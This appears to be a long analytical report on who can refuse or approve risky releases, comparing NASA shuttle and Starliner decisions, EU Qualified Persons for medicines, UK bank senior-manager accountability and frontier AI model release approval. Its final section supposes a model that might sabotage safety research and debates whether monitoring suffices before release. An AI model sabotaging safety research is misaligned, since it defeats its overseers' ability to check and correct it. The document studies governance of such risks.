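The decision is better judged by what the people involved knew and did beforehand. By that standard, NASA handled dissent clearly better in 2006 than in 1986. The 1986 objections had stopped two levels below the top, whereas Griffin, who made the 2006 decision, heard the objections directly from two senior officials outside the shuttle programme. Both men kept their jobs and left their objections on the record. Griffin gave his reasons publicly, under his own name, so no inquiry would have been needed to establish who had accepted the risk if the shuttle had been lost.

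It was much weaker as a right to refuse. The Columbia board had wanted an authority with complete control over waivers, but NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both said no and the shuttle flew anyway. Griffin headed both lines of authority and also answered to the White House and Congress for finishing the station, so safety and schedule were not separate at his level. No outside regulator had a say, whereas the Military Aviation Authority has a say in the choice of British duty holders.

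If the station had really removed the danger to the crew, Griffin was mostly risking a spacecraft and the future of a programme, and the head of the agency could reasonably make that choice over the safety officials' objections. But if the foam ramps had crippled *Discovery*, a rescue shuttle would have had to launch soon afterwards with similar ramps. The plan to shelter on the station also depended on the crew detecting the damage. It was a good plan, but NASA had never had to use it, and Griffin's case relied on it heavily. On balance, the process worked well for hearing dissent, but it did not test whether a refusal could stop a launch that the administrator wanted.

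### Dissent during the Starliner test

NASA's technical authorities faced a harder test with Boeing's Starliner capsule. It launched on its first crewed flight on 5 June 2024, carrying astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. Five thrusters failed as it approached the space station, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA then had to decide whether to bring the astronauts home in it.

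NASA published its investigators' findings in February 2026. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes their account of how managers treated dissent. The leaders of NASA's commercial crew programme and Boeing's team seemed to have decided early that Starliner should bring the crew back. The technical authorities felt that managers undervalued or ignored their views. Others stopped speaking up. One person remembered colleagues saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants."

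The burden of proof had moved again. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that some staff felt NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The investigators interviewed 66 people, and several brought up the hostile tone of the meetings without being asked. Without a published agenda, staff felt they had to attend every meeting in case it settled how the crew would return.

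The doubters nevertheless got their way. According to the passage Roberto quotes, it took "governance intervention" to ensure that engineers analysed more data before the final decision. NASA brought Starliner back empty in September 2024, and Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March. During Starliner's descent another thruster failed, leaving only one to control the capsule in that direction. If that one had failed too, a crew on board would have died. Starliner landed safely, so the two astronauts would have survived, but they would have come much closer to disaster than the programme's leaders had expected.

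This is stronger evidence for technical authority than STS-121, because here the objectors changed the outcome. They also had an unusually good alternative, since the astronauts could wait on the station and come home on a second type of spacecraft. Some interviewees thought senior managers who had worked on the shuttle were slow to see this, because for most of the shuttle's history there had been no other way to get a crew back.

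Objections had less effect before the launch, when saying no would have meant another delay. Thrusters had failed on both uncrewed test flights, and ground tests had already suggested they could overheat. NASA accepted the risk without resolving the problem. In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date, so a deadline was usually close enough to make a new objection unwelcome.

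The people who approved the flight also knew too little about the capsule. In *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), a letter to staff, NASA's administrator wrote that the agency's "limited-touch" approach to the contract had left it without the knowledge to certify the spacecraft confidently. In June, NASA's inspector general similarly found that the agency had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience in spaceflight (NASA OIG, 2026). Even a technical authority with its own budget needs data on a thruster to judge it.

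It was also unclear during the mission who should decide on the crew's return. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, said that this would have been much clearer if NASA had formally declared a mishap soon after the docking, as its rules allow. NASA did so only in February 2026. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* reports that NASA has since revised the commercial crew programme's governance to clarify who does what during a mission, and that both NASA and Boeing have changed some managers. Starliner's next flight will carry only cargo, and Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reports that no astronauts will fly in the capsule until 2028.

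## Medicines: the Qualified Person who must certify every batch

A European medicines company may not sell a batch of medicine until a named professional, its Qualified Person (QP), has certified it. The head of the company cannot overrule a QP who refuses, whereas NASA's administrator could launch a shuttle over the objections of the agency's chief engineer and chief safety officer.

The role dates from a 1975 directive, and *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) sets out the current rules. To get the authorisation it needs to manufacture medicines in the EU, a company must have the services of at least one Qualified Person (QP). It must then keep a QP "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. Britain has the same role under the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 and kept it after leaving the EU. If a QP in the EU has already certified a batch, a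 British importer can rely on that certificate, and a "responsible person (import)" checks that it exists.

The QP decides a narrower question than a military duty holder does. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of its guide to good manufacturing practice, gives the company that holds the marketing authorisation (the approval to sell the medicine) ultimate responsibility for the medicine's safety, quality and effectiveness over its lifetime. The QP is responsible for whether each batch complies with the law, the marketing authorisation and good manufacturing practice. The QP does not decide whether a drug's benefits justify its side effects, because regulators decided that when they approved it.

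### One batch from factory to market

In a hypothetical case, Weber is the Qualified Person at a German company that sells blood-pressure tablets. An Indian supplier makes the active substance, a factory in Ireland presses the tablets, and Weber's company packs them. Batch 217 contains 300,000 tablets.

The Irish factory has its own QP, who sends Weber a signed confirmation that the factory did its part properly. Weber can take responsibility for the whole batch or share it with the Irish QP, who then answers for the pressing. If they share it, a written agreement must set out who is responsible for what, including who assesses the effect of anything that goes wrong. If the finished tablets had come from outside the EU, the company would normally have had to retest the batch in full after import, unless the EU had an agreement with the exporting country.

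Weber may also rely on an outside firm's audit of the Indian supplier. Somebody has to assess and approve the audit report in writing, and Weber should know the result of any audit critical to quality before certifying the batch. These rules require more than QinetiQ did on the Nimrod, when it signed off work without having read any of BAE's reports, but they don't require Weber to read every audit in full.

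Once the company has packed the batch, only three checks are Weber's alone. Weber must personally ensure that the manufacturing authorisation permits the certification, that the batch meets any additional national requirements and that the certification goes into a register. Weber is responsible for 21 further points but may delegate the work to trained staff or outside firms. They include:

- complete records, with all the required checks made during production;
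- test results that match the approved specification;
- an account of the whole supply chain, back to the makers of the starting materials;
- investigations finished to a level that supports certification;
- no current complaint or recall that counts against the batch.

The checks that Weber has to make personally are therefore mostly legal and clerical, while nearly all the checks on things that could hurt a patient can be delegated. No single person could do all that work for every batch, and the annex accepts that QPs must rely on the company's quality system. It says they should have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded", but whether they do depends a good deal on how conscientious they are and how closely inspectors look.

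Suppose the records show that a dryer in Ireland ran five degrees too hot for half an hour. If the tablets still meet every registered specification, Weber may certify them, provided staff have investigated thoroughly and concluded that the effect on the batch is negligible. Staff must also correct the cause. That conclusion about the effect is harder to reach for biological medicines, such as vaccines, because, the Commission warns, any departure from the approved process can have unexpected effects.

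Weber has much less discretion when a batch fails a test. Suppose the specification requires each tablet to contain 95% to 105% of the stated dose, and the laboratory measures 92%. The allowance for deviations covers only products that meet their specifications, so Weber cannot certify the batch on the grounds that the shortfall is harmless, even if cardiologists would agree. An investigation might find that the laboratory made a mistake, and a valid new test could then clear the batch. Otherwise, Weber has a duty to refuse certification.

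If the Qualified Person refuses to certify Batch 217, it stays at the factory or in quarantine at another approved site. Labels, locked areas or software must keep it out of saleable stock. Annex 16 has no procedure for a managing director to release the batch anyway, whereas an operational commander can send a helicopter beyond the limit set by its duty holder by personally accepting the risk.

The company could look for a more willing QP. Large manufacturers often have several, and neither Article 51 of the directive nor Annex 16 bars a company from taking a refused batch to another QP. The register is for certifications, so a refusal need not appear in it. Thiokol obtained its signature for *Challenger* in much the same way, when Kilminster signed after McDonald had declined. However, a second QP who certified Batch 217 would become personally responsible for a batch whose records contain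 a failed test, and inspectors can enter the premises and read those records at any time.

Under US federal aviation rules, an airline captain and a licensed dispatcher on the ground are jointly responsible for planning each scheduled flight, and they may sign the release only if both believe the flight can be made safely. If the dispatcher sees a line of storms that the captain thinks is passable, the flight doesn't leave as planned. The dispatcher may delegate the signing but not the decision. Each has information that the other may lack, and a manager who wants the flight to leave has to persuade both. However, they work for the same airline, so they face some of the same commercial pressure.

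### Independence on the company's payroll

A QP usually needs a university degree of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related science, covering twelve subjects from organic chemistry to toxicology. A QP also needs two years' practical experience of testing medicines at an authorised manufacturer, though a longer degree can shorten this. In Britain, professional bodies for pharmacists, chemists and biologists assess candidates jointly. These requirements make a QP more likely to understand a suspicious test result. They also give the QP a qualification that other companies need, which makes falling out with the current employer less frightening.

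The law also protects the QP's role. The European Parliament and Council made the QP responsible for each batch "without prejudice to his relationship" with the manufacturer, so a QP who certifies a bad batch cannot plead that the boss ordered it. The manufacturer must enable the QP to do the job, for example by providing the necessary facilities, and must tell the regulator immediately if it replaces the QP unexpectedly. If Weber's company dismissed Weber the day after the refusal, the regulator would find out and could send an inspector to ask why, a protection that Britain's military duty holders do not have.

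QPs also face discipline from outside the company. The European Parliament and Council required member states to enforce QPs' duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. A member state may allow a QP to be suspended as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. Criminal penalties depend on national law. In England, a QP whose gross negligence killed a patient could in principle be charged with manslaughter, as the optometrist in *R v Rose* was. *Current Activities of the EQPA* reports that the European QP Association surveyed its members on personal liability and options for insuring against it.

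All these penalties are for failing in the QP's duties, which in practice mostly means certifying a batch that should have failed. A QP who is too cautious has little to fear from the regulator but may have a good deal to fear from the employer. That is probably the right balance for a safety role, but it works only if inspectors have a realistic chance of finding bad certificates. If they don't, the only consequence a QP can be sure of is the employer's displeasure when a batch is refused.

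The manufacturer also pays the QP. NASA's technical authorities get their funding from outside the programmes they check, but the directive has no similar arrangement. Article 46 requires the company to report an unexpected replacement of its QP, but does not forbid it to dismiss a QP for refusing a batch. The directive also allows a suitably qualified owner to act as the company's QP. Such an owner would personally lose money by refusing a batch, and nobody else in the company would have to agree to its release.

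A QP does not have to be an employee, so some manufacturers use contractors. A contractor with six clients can more easily afford to lose one than an employee can afford to lose a job. But the contractor will probably know less about each factory, and a client can quietly get rid of a difficult contractor by not renewing the contract. QPs also do not always have to be at the site to sign. The QP association asked its members about remote certification during the COVID-19 pandemic, and *Survey of QPs on Remote Certification* (Pharmaceutical Technology Europe, 2021) reported that some QPs still lacked information about the adapted procedures.

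### When refusing causes a shortage

Commercial pressure is easy to recognise and, for a conscientious QP, fairly easy to resist. It is harder to refuse when patients need the medicine. The QP association sent a survey about this to nearly 1,800 of its members, and 413 replied. The association asked them to imagine that an inspection had found a site in the manufacturing chain did not comply with good manufacturing practice, and that withholding the medicine would cause a shortage.

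In the *European QP Association Survey on the Certification of Batches with GMP Issues*, 44% of respondents were willing to certify such a batch to avoid a shortage. This rose to 60% for a critical medicine, meaning one that had no suitable alternative and without which patients could die or suffer severe harm. More than 90% thought they would need to contact the authorities first.

On the standard certificate, the QP certifies that every stage of manufacture was "in full compliance with the GMP [good manufacturing practice] requirements of the EU". So a large share of these QPs were prepared to certify a batch after inspectors had publicly found that one of the sites did not comply. They weren't necessarily reckless, because a site can fail an inspection over its record-keeping and still produce sound tablets, and a patient with a life-threatening disease may be much safer with those tablets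 than without them. The patient needs somebody to compare these risks, but the rules require the QP to decide whether the batch complies.

QPs are badly placed to make that comparison alone, and their near-unanimity about calling the authorities suggests they know this. A regulator can find out how much stock other companies hold and how ill the patients are. But the answers concern a hypothetical case. Fewer than a quarter of the members the association asked replied, and those who did may have had the strongest views. The answers don't show how often QPs have certified such batches, or how many did so because a manager pressured them.

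### What the 2026 reform changes

The EU has just replaced the 2001 directive. The new directive enters into force on 23 December 2026, and most of its provisions apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), an announcement by EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines.

The negotiations left the role largely unchanged. In the compromise text that the Council of the EU circulated in February 2026, a QP must still certify every batch, and the regulator must still be told at once if a QP is replaced unexpectedly. The text also requires the QP to live and work in the EU. The company and the QP must both ensure that the QP's practical experience suits the products, so someone who has only tested tablets should not certify gene therapies. *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, a trade news report, said that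 the qualification rules had moved to an annex without bringing "real relief", presumably for companies that find QPs hard to recruit.

If a regulator suspends a Qualified Person, the suspension covers all the manufacturing authorisations concerned. A contractor who certifies batches for six clients could therefore lose the work for all six by certifying one bad batch, which is a strong reason to refuse to certify it.

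The other change concerns medicines whose final steps are carried out at several smaller sites, for instance near the patients. The QP at the central site must supervise these satellites and audit them regularly, with in-person visits. The company must give the QP resources in proportion to the satellites' number and activity. Without enough resources, a QP with many satellites could face the same problem as British military duty holders with several aircraft types, who told auditors that checking everyone had become unmanageable.

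### Why it is easier to refuse a batch

Weber can refuse Batch 217 without having to prove that the tablets are dangerous. The company proposed the 95% limit, and a regulator approved it, long before the batch was made. Nobody can accuse Weber of inventing a rule at the last minute, as Mulloy accused Thiokol of doing before the *Challenger* launch. Somebody would have to write a comparable specification for a frontier AI model before a signer could refuse it on the same basis.

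A refusal also costs the company less than grounding a fleet or postponing a launch. The company loses 300,000 tablets, but it can investigate the fault and sell Batch 218 if it passes. A busy QP certifies batches all year, so the company can expect and plan for an occasional refusal. Medicines in short supply are the exception, and the QPs in the survey wavered about refusing those.

Checking a batch against its specification protects patients only from the dangers the specification covers. In July 2018, regulators across Europe recalled batches of valsartan, a common blood-pressure drug, because the active substance from a Chinese supplier, Zhejiang Huahai, contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. The supplier had changed its manufacturing process in 2012, and the new process could produce NDMA as an impurity. Routine tests did not cover NDMA. Batches had been reaching European patients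 for years, each with a QP's certificate, and a QP who carefully compared them with the approved specification would have found no reason to refuse.

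## British banks: personal responsibility for senior managers

Each senior manager in a British bank is responsible for a defined part of the business, such as its finances or its computer systems. If the bank breaks the rules in that area, regulators can penalise the manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Unlike the Qualified Person who must certify every batch of medicine, senior managers do not have to sign before each risky activity, and the rules give them no formal power to stop one.

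### Why Parliament wanted names

Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in 2012, after the financial crisis and a scandal over banks manipulating interest rates. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the commission complained that senior bankers had avoided accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". It argued that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", and wanted named people to hold the most important responsibilities.

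Under the Approved Persons Regime, regulators already vetted people before they took senior jobs. Lord Turnbull, a member of the commission, told the House of Lords that this system only controlled entry to senior posts, and sometimes failed even at that. According to Parallel Parliament's transcript of the debate, *Banking* (2013), his example was Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister who had chaired the Co-operative Bank. Once people were in post, the system had little effect on how they behaved. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how banks treat customers, acknowledged in its *PCBS response* that there had often been "little realistic prospect of enforcement action" against senior individuals.

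In its *Government response to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards*, the UK government accepted the main recommendations and promised to create a criminal offence of reckless misconduct by senior bankers. The offence Parliament enacted covers a senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail, and carries a maximum sentence of seven years in prison.

### How the regime works

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in March 2016. The FCA runs it jointly with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes the main requirements:

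- One or both regulators must approve a senior manager before that person takes up the job.
- Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists the duties that person answers for.
- The bank keeps a responsibilities map, which shows how these duties fit together across its management.
- Senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is under effective control and complies with the rules.

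If a bank's payment system fails, the regulators can therefore look up which senior manager was responsible for it. The manager may have delegated the work, but the Bank of England wrote in *BoE response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* that delegation "must not dilute the responsibility" of the most senior people.

The "certification" in the regime's name applies to staff below this level whose work could seriously harm the bank or its customers. Employers, rather than the regulators, must certify every year that these staff are fit for their jobs. Employers must also exchange references covering the previous six years, so that someone with a bad record can't hide it by moving to another bank.

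In the year to September 2020, firms made 1,360 applications for approval of senior managers. The PRA approved 1,146 and firms withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected a candidate, though some withdrawals may have been rejections in effect.

The regime does not require the responsible manager to agree before a launch. A chief information officer who distrusts a new computer system can argue against switching it on, but may be overruled and still be answerable for the system afterwards. Banks can add their own sign-off, as TSB did in 2018.

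### The burden of proof

The commission had wanted a tougher standard. Under the law Parliament passed in 2013, if a bank broke a rule, the senior manager responsible for the area where it happened would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could prove they had taken reasonable steps. British military flying also puts the burden of proof on the person running the risk.

In October 2015, five months before the regime began, the Treasury announced that it would drop the reversal. It planned to extend the regime from banks to the rest of the financial industry, including many small firms, and thought a reversed burden would be disproportionate for them. CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013) had also raised the legal concern that the reversal might conflict with the presumption of innocence if prosecutors brought criminal charges over the same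 events. Critics saw the change as a concession to the banks, which had lobbied against the reversal.

The regulator now has to prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for that area, and that the manager did not take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, said the change made little difference to the substance of the regime. He was probably right about cases with good records. The change matters more where nobody wrote anything down, because a manager with no evidence of having acted would have lost under the original rule and may win under the present one. The original rule would also have given managers a stronger reason to document everything they did, whether or not it made the bank safer.

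### TSB's computer migration

TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and expected to save money by moving it to a version of Sabadell's own platform. SABIS, Sabadell's computing subsidiary, would build and run the new platform.

Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for designing and managing the migration and for TSB's relationship with SABIS. He was also the named owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt the bank's services. Before joining TSB in 2015, he had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), which sets out its case against him, he helped persuade TSB to choose Sabadell's platform over a copy of the Lloyds one.

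TSB first planned to migrate in November 2017. When the work fell behind, Abarca played a key part in postponing the migration, so he was evidently able to tell colleagues that the bank wasn't ready. The new plan included 15 principles for limiting the risk, mostly through testing. By January 2018 that plan was also late, and the bank's risk staff warned that TSB would have to depart from three of the principles to keep to an April date.

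TSB had moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and there were problems with each group it moved. In October 2017 Abarca and other executives reported that some failures came from defects that testing had missed, and that recovery had been too slow. SABIS depended on 85 other suppliers, with which TSB had no direct contracts. SABIS acknowledged that TSB might not be able to see enough of the risks these suppliers posed.

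The final decisions took two weeks.

| Date in April 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 | SABIS asks the four suppliers it considers critical to confirm that they are ready |
| 5 | SABIS writes to Abarca that it is confident, although some tests are unfinished and one supplier has not replied |
| 10 | The last supplier replies; TSB's board meets to decide whether to give up its fallback option, a copy of the Lloyds platform |
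| 12 | TSB gives Lloyds formal notice, which ends the fallback option |
| 17 | SABIS's remaining tests finish; Abarca signs his statement to the board |
| 18 | The board considers the recommendation to migrate |
| 20–22 | TSB migrates |

TSB required each member of its executive committee to attest in writing that their part of the bank was ready. The attestations were identical, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS. He wrote that SABIS "is prepared" and had confirmed to him that it "will have performed its obligations" by the migration. He added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

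The confirmation was weaker than this suggested. SABIS was predicting the results of unfinished tests when it wrote in its letter that it felt "comfortable" they would reveal no cause for concern. All but one of the critical suppliers had listed tasks or tests they still had to complete. Abarca knew that work was outstanding when they wrote, but he did not ask them or SABIS for an updated confirmation in the days before the decision. He also did not check whether SABIS had critically examined what its suppliers told it.

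The board could not easily have spotted the problem. It received a 972-page memorandum, but SABIS's letter was not in it or in any other board papers. The letter was in an online store of evidence, and the board relied on Abarca's paragraph instead.

TSB's customer data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did systems in the bank's 550 branches. Some customers had trouble with card payments, and there were data breaches. It was practically impossible for TSB to return to the Lloyds platform after the migration. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took about eight months to resolve fully. An AI company can usually withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but if it publishes the model for anyone to download, it faces the same problem as TSB because it cannot practically reverse the release.

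### What reasonable steps would have been

The PRA concluded that Abarca had failed to take reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised SABIS properly. According to its findings, he should have:

- ensured that TSB formally reassessed SABIS's ability and capacity as the project went on, including after the failures in the services that moved early;
- obtained sufficient assurance, himself or through his team, about what SABIS and its critical suppliers had actually completed;
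- obtained sufficient assurance that SABIS was managing those suppliers properly, including whether it had robust testing, monitoring and control over them;
- considered SABIS's ability to deliver the remaining services as part of an overall view of the risks;
- considered properly whether he could rely on SABIS's confirmation without further investigation or challenge.

Having contracts that complied with the PRA's rules was not enough. Abarca also had to find out what was happening under them.

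These requirements are demanding but realistic. The PRA judged that Abarca's conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his job. It did not expect him to test the platform himself or guarantee that it would work. If he had pressed SABIS and obtained evidence of completed work, and the migration had still failed, he would have had a good defence. But the PRA did not specify how much assurance would have been "sufficient", so another chief information officer cannot tell from the list exactly when to stop asking.

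It is less certain that these steps would have saved the migration. The immediate causes of its failure were mainly faults in configuration, capacity and coding. If Abarca had written to the suppliers again, they might have sent another confident reply. Closer questions about testing would have had a better chance of exposing the faults, and the October report had given him a specific reason to ask them.

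The PRA and FCA fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022, and the bank paid customers £32.7 million in redress, as Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* reported. The following April, almost five years after the migration, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, or between five and six weeks' pay. It calculated the fine as 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, less 30% because he settled early. The PRA made no finding of dishonesty or recklessness.

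Abarca was in some respects a poor choice of signer. He ran the migration and was responsible for its main risk, and he vouched for a supplier he had once led. Someone outside the project might have read SABIS's letter more sceptically. TSB had separate risk and audit staff who gave the board their opinions, and consultants wrote more than 40 reports, but the board relied on Abarca to tell it whether SABIS was ready.

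### Whether personal responsibility changes conduct

For its 2020 evaluation, the PRA sent a voluntary survey to 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. One part went to the senior manager overseeing the regime in each firm, and another to the team that ran it.

| Survey answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Senior managers who saw positive, meaningful changes in behaviour across the industry | 94% |
| Senior managers who saw positive changes in their own and close colleagues' working practices | 83% |
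| Firms reporting that the regime had increased risk aversion in the industry | About 50% |
| Firms that had not found senior roles harder to fill because of the regime | 83% |

*Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* records Lindsay Reid's objection that the sample covered less than a tenth of the 1,500 firms concerned. A well-chosen sample of 120 can still give a fair idea of opinion across those firms. A more serious problem is that the regulator was asking people responsible for the regime whether it worked. The PRA itself urged "a degree of caution" in interpreting the answers.

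A survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, avoids part of this problem because it asked bank employees about their leaders. The share who agreed that senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose modestly from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Some of the rise may reflect changes in which banks took part, or a general recovery in behaviour after the scandals.

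The evidence of what firms did is less encouraging. In about four and a half years, firms sent the PRA only 16 notifications of disciplinary action against senior managers for breaking the conduct rules, although there were about 7,850 senior posts. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 incidents that led them to cut someone's variable pay, but the PRA could not show that the regime had added to the effect of earlier pay rules.

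The increase in risk aversion could be good or bad. Parliament wanted bankers to be more careful, so a manager who delays a risky computer migration is acting as intended. But some firms attributed part of the increase to uncertainty about what records the regulators expected. If managers respond by collecting more emails to show an investigator, customers may be no safer.

Historical evidence suggests that having more to lose can make bankers more careful. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, 2021) studied banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. Changes to marriage law had protected some household property from creditors, but only for couples who married afterwards. Banks whose managers had this protection borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. But managers without it could lose much of their household's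 wealth if their bank failed. A fine of a few weeks' pay, years later, is a much weaker threat, though being publicly named and losing a career may matter more than the money.

The chance of a penalty has also been small. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* reported that by September 2020 the FCA had opened 34 investigations under the regime, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine, on Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, who had tried to identify a whistleblower. Most of the nearly 50,000 firms in the regime had joined only in December 2019, so the low total partly reflects how new the regime was. The PRA had opened 26 investigations into individuals since January 2016, but most of the cases it had completed concerned breaches of older rules.

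By April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. Staley's case concerned his treatment of a whistleblower. Abarca's is more relevant to a release decision, because the PRA penalised him for giving an assurance without sufficiently checking the basis for it.

### Lighter rules in 2025 and 2026

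The UK government has since tried to reduce the burden of the regime. In its 2025 consultation, it credited the regime with improving standards but acknowledged the administrative cost. In its *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*, published in 2026, it confirmed that it aimed to halve the regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability "robust". It also proposed to shorten the legal deadline for approving a senior manager from three months to two, a target the regulators were already working towards voluntarily.

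Faster approval does little to weaken anyone's responsibility afterwards, but cuts to the documents need more care. Abarca shared TSB's duties on outsourcing with another senior manager, and the PRA could hold him responsible for SABIS partly because the bank's records assigned it to him. Without a clear record, each manager could have said that SABIS was the other's job.

### Responsibility for AI in banks

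The regime has no separate senior manager for AI, so responsibility falls to whoever runs the part of the business that uses it. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's report *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026) criticised the authorities for a "wait and see" approach. It recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on the level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers when AI could harm customers. A manager can ask a supplier for test results, as Abarca should have done, but may still be unable to explain why a model refused a particular customer a loan.

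FIN's *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026) reported that the Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England rejected the "wait and see" description. They argued that existing rules covered AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA pointed to a 2024 update on how the regime applies to AI, and to the Mills Review, which it had commissioned on the future of AI in retail finance. That review left the regime unchanged, but A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expected the FCA to clarify how the regime would apply to autonomous AI.

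In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expected, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) summarised it as a reminder that obligations remain with the firm and its senior managers.

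That establishes who is responsible for a bank's use of AI, but not how much checking is enough. The case against Abarca offers some guidance. A bank that buys a model from an AI lab depends on the lab's account of its tests, as TSB depended on SABIS. The bank's senior manager would be unwise to repeat the lab's assurance to the board without asking which tests were complete, what they had found and whether the bank's own trials had produced similar results.

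The lab's managers are outside the regime unless their company is an authorised financial firm. The Treasury Committee wanted the government to designate major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would let the financial regulators oversee the services these providers supply to banks. The Treasury replied in April that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions during the year. Designation would apply to the company, so it would not by itself make anyone at an AI lab personally answerable for releasing a model.

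## Who approves a model release at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At Anthropic, two people approve the release of a frontier model: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the company's safety framework. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. At Google DeepMind, internal councils decide. All three labs wrote their own rules and can change them, as the Ministry of Defence can change its rules on duty holders.

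### Anthropic's two approvers

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company's experts assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report, which must explain whether the benefits justify the risks that remain after safeguards. Other staff look for gaps in the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) then review the report and feedback and make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it.

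The two officers report their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who have the power to choose a majority of its directors. The officers must include the staff's criticism with their report. This rule should prevent what happened before the *Challenger* launch, when the director of Marshall saw Kilminster's signature but not McDonald's objection. But the board and the trust normally hear about a decision after the officers have made it.

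Risk Reports appear every three to six months, so a model can come out between two of them. If a new public model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already publicly analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis, but Anthropic itself judges whether a model is different enough to need one. The RSO still has a role in releases between reports, because the RSO's duties include approving deployment decisions.

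In a hypothetical case, tests leave some doubt about whether a new model would sabotage safety research if Anthropic's staff relied on it heavily. The chief executive thinks the monitoring is good enough to release the model, but the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) wants another month of tests. The policy has no procedure for resolving this disagreement. It has both officers make the determination, which most naturally means that both must approve a release, so the RSO would have a veto. But Anthropic has not written this down, and the chief executive could argue that the policy only requires both officers to take part.

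If a competitor released a similar model with less monitoring, Anthropic's chief executive might argue that releasing Anthropic's model would add little to the existing danger. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis. If it plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. A chief executive who wanted to avoid that vote could claim that the model was safe enough regardless of the competitor's release. The RSO could presumably still insist on the vote, since the RSO decides how to interpret the policy.

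### The RSO's position

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, was the first RSO. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. A co-founder understands the evidence and is hard to push out, but also helps build the models and owns part of the company, and so has much to gain from releasing them. Robert Lund had a similar problem at Thiokol, where he was both the head of engineering and a manager.

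An RSO who was not a co-founder would be more exposed to dismissal. Anthropic's policy describes the RSO as "a designated member of staff" but has no rules on who appoints the RSO, what qualifications the post requires, how long it lasts or who can dismiss the holder. A medicines company must report the unexpected replacement of its Qualified Person, but Anthropic's policy would not require it to tell anyone if it replaced its RSO the day after the RSO refused to approve a release.

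Anthropic promises to protect staff who report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. They can report anonymously, and they can bypass the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) by going to an executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a director. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

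This would help an employee who thought the RSO had approved something the policy forbids, but it would do less for an RSO who refused a release the policy allows, because nobody would have broken a rule.

Anthropic employees have a fair chance of noticing a weak report because the company must share the full text with at least 200 of them and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have ordinary clearance. Until July 2026, all of those staff were entitled to the full text. Anthropic changed this because some of the information was highly sensitive and the company was growing.

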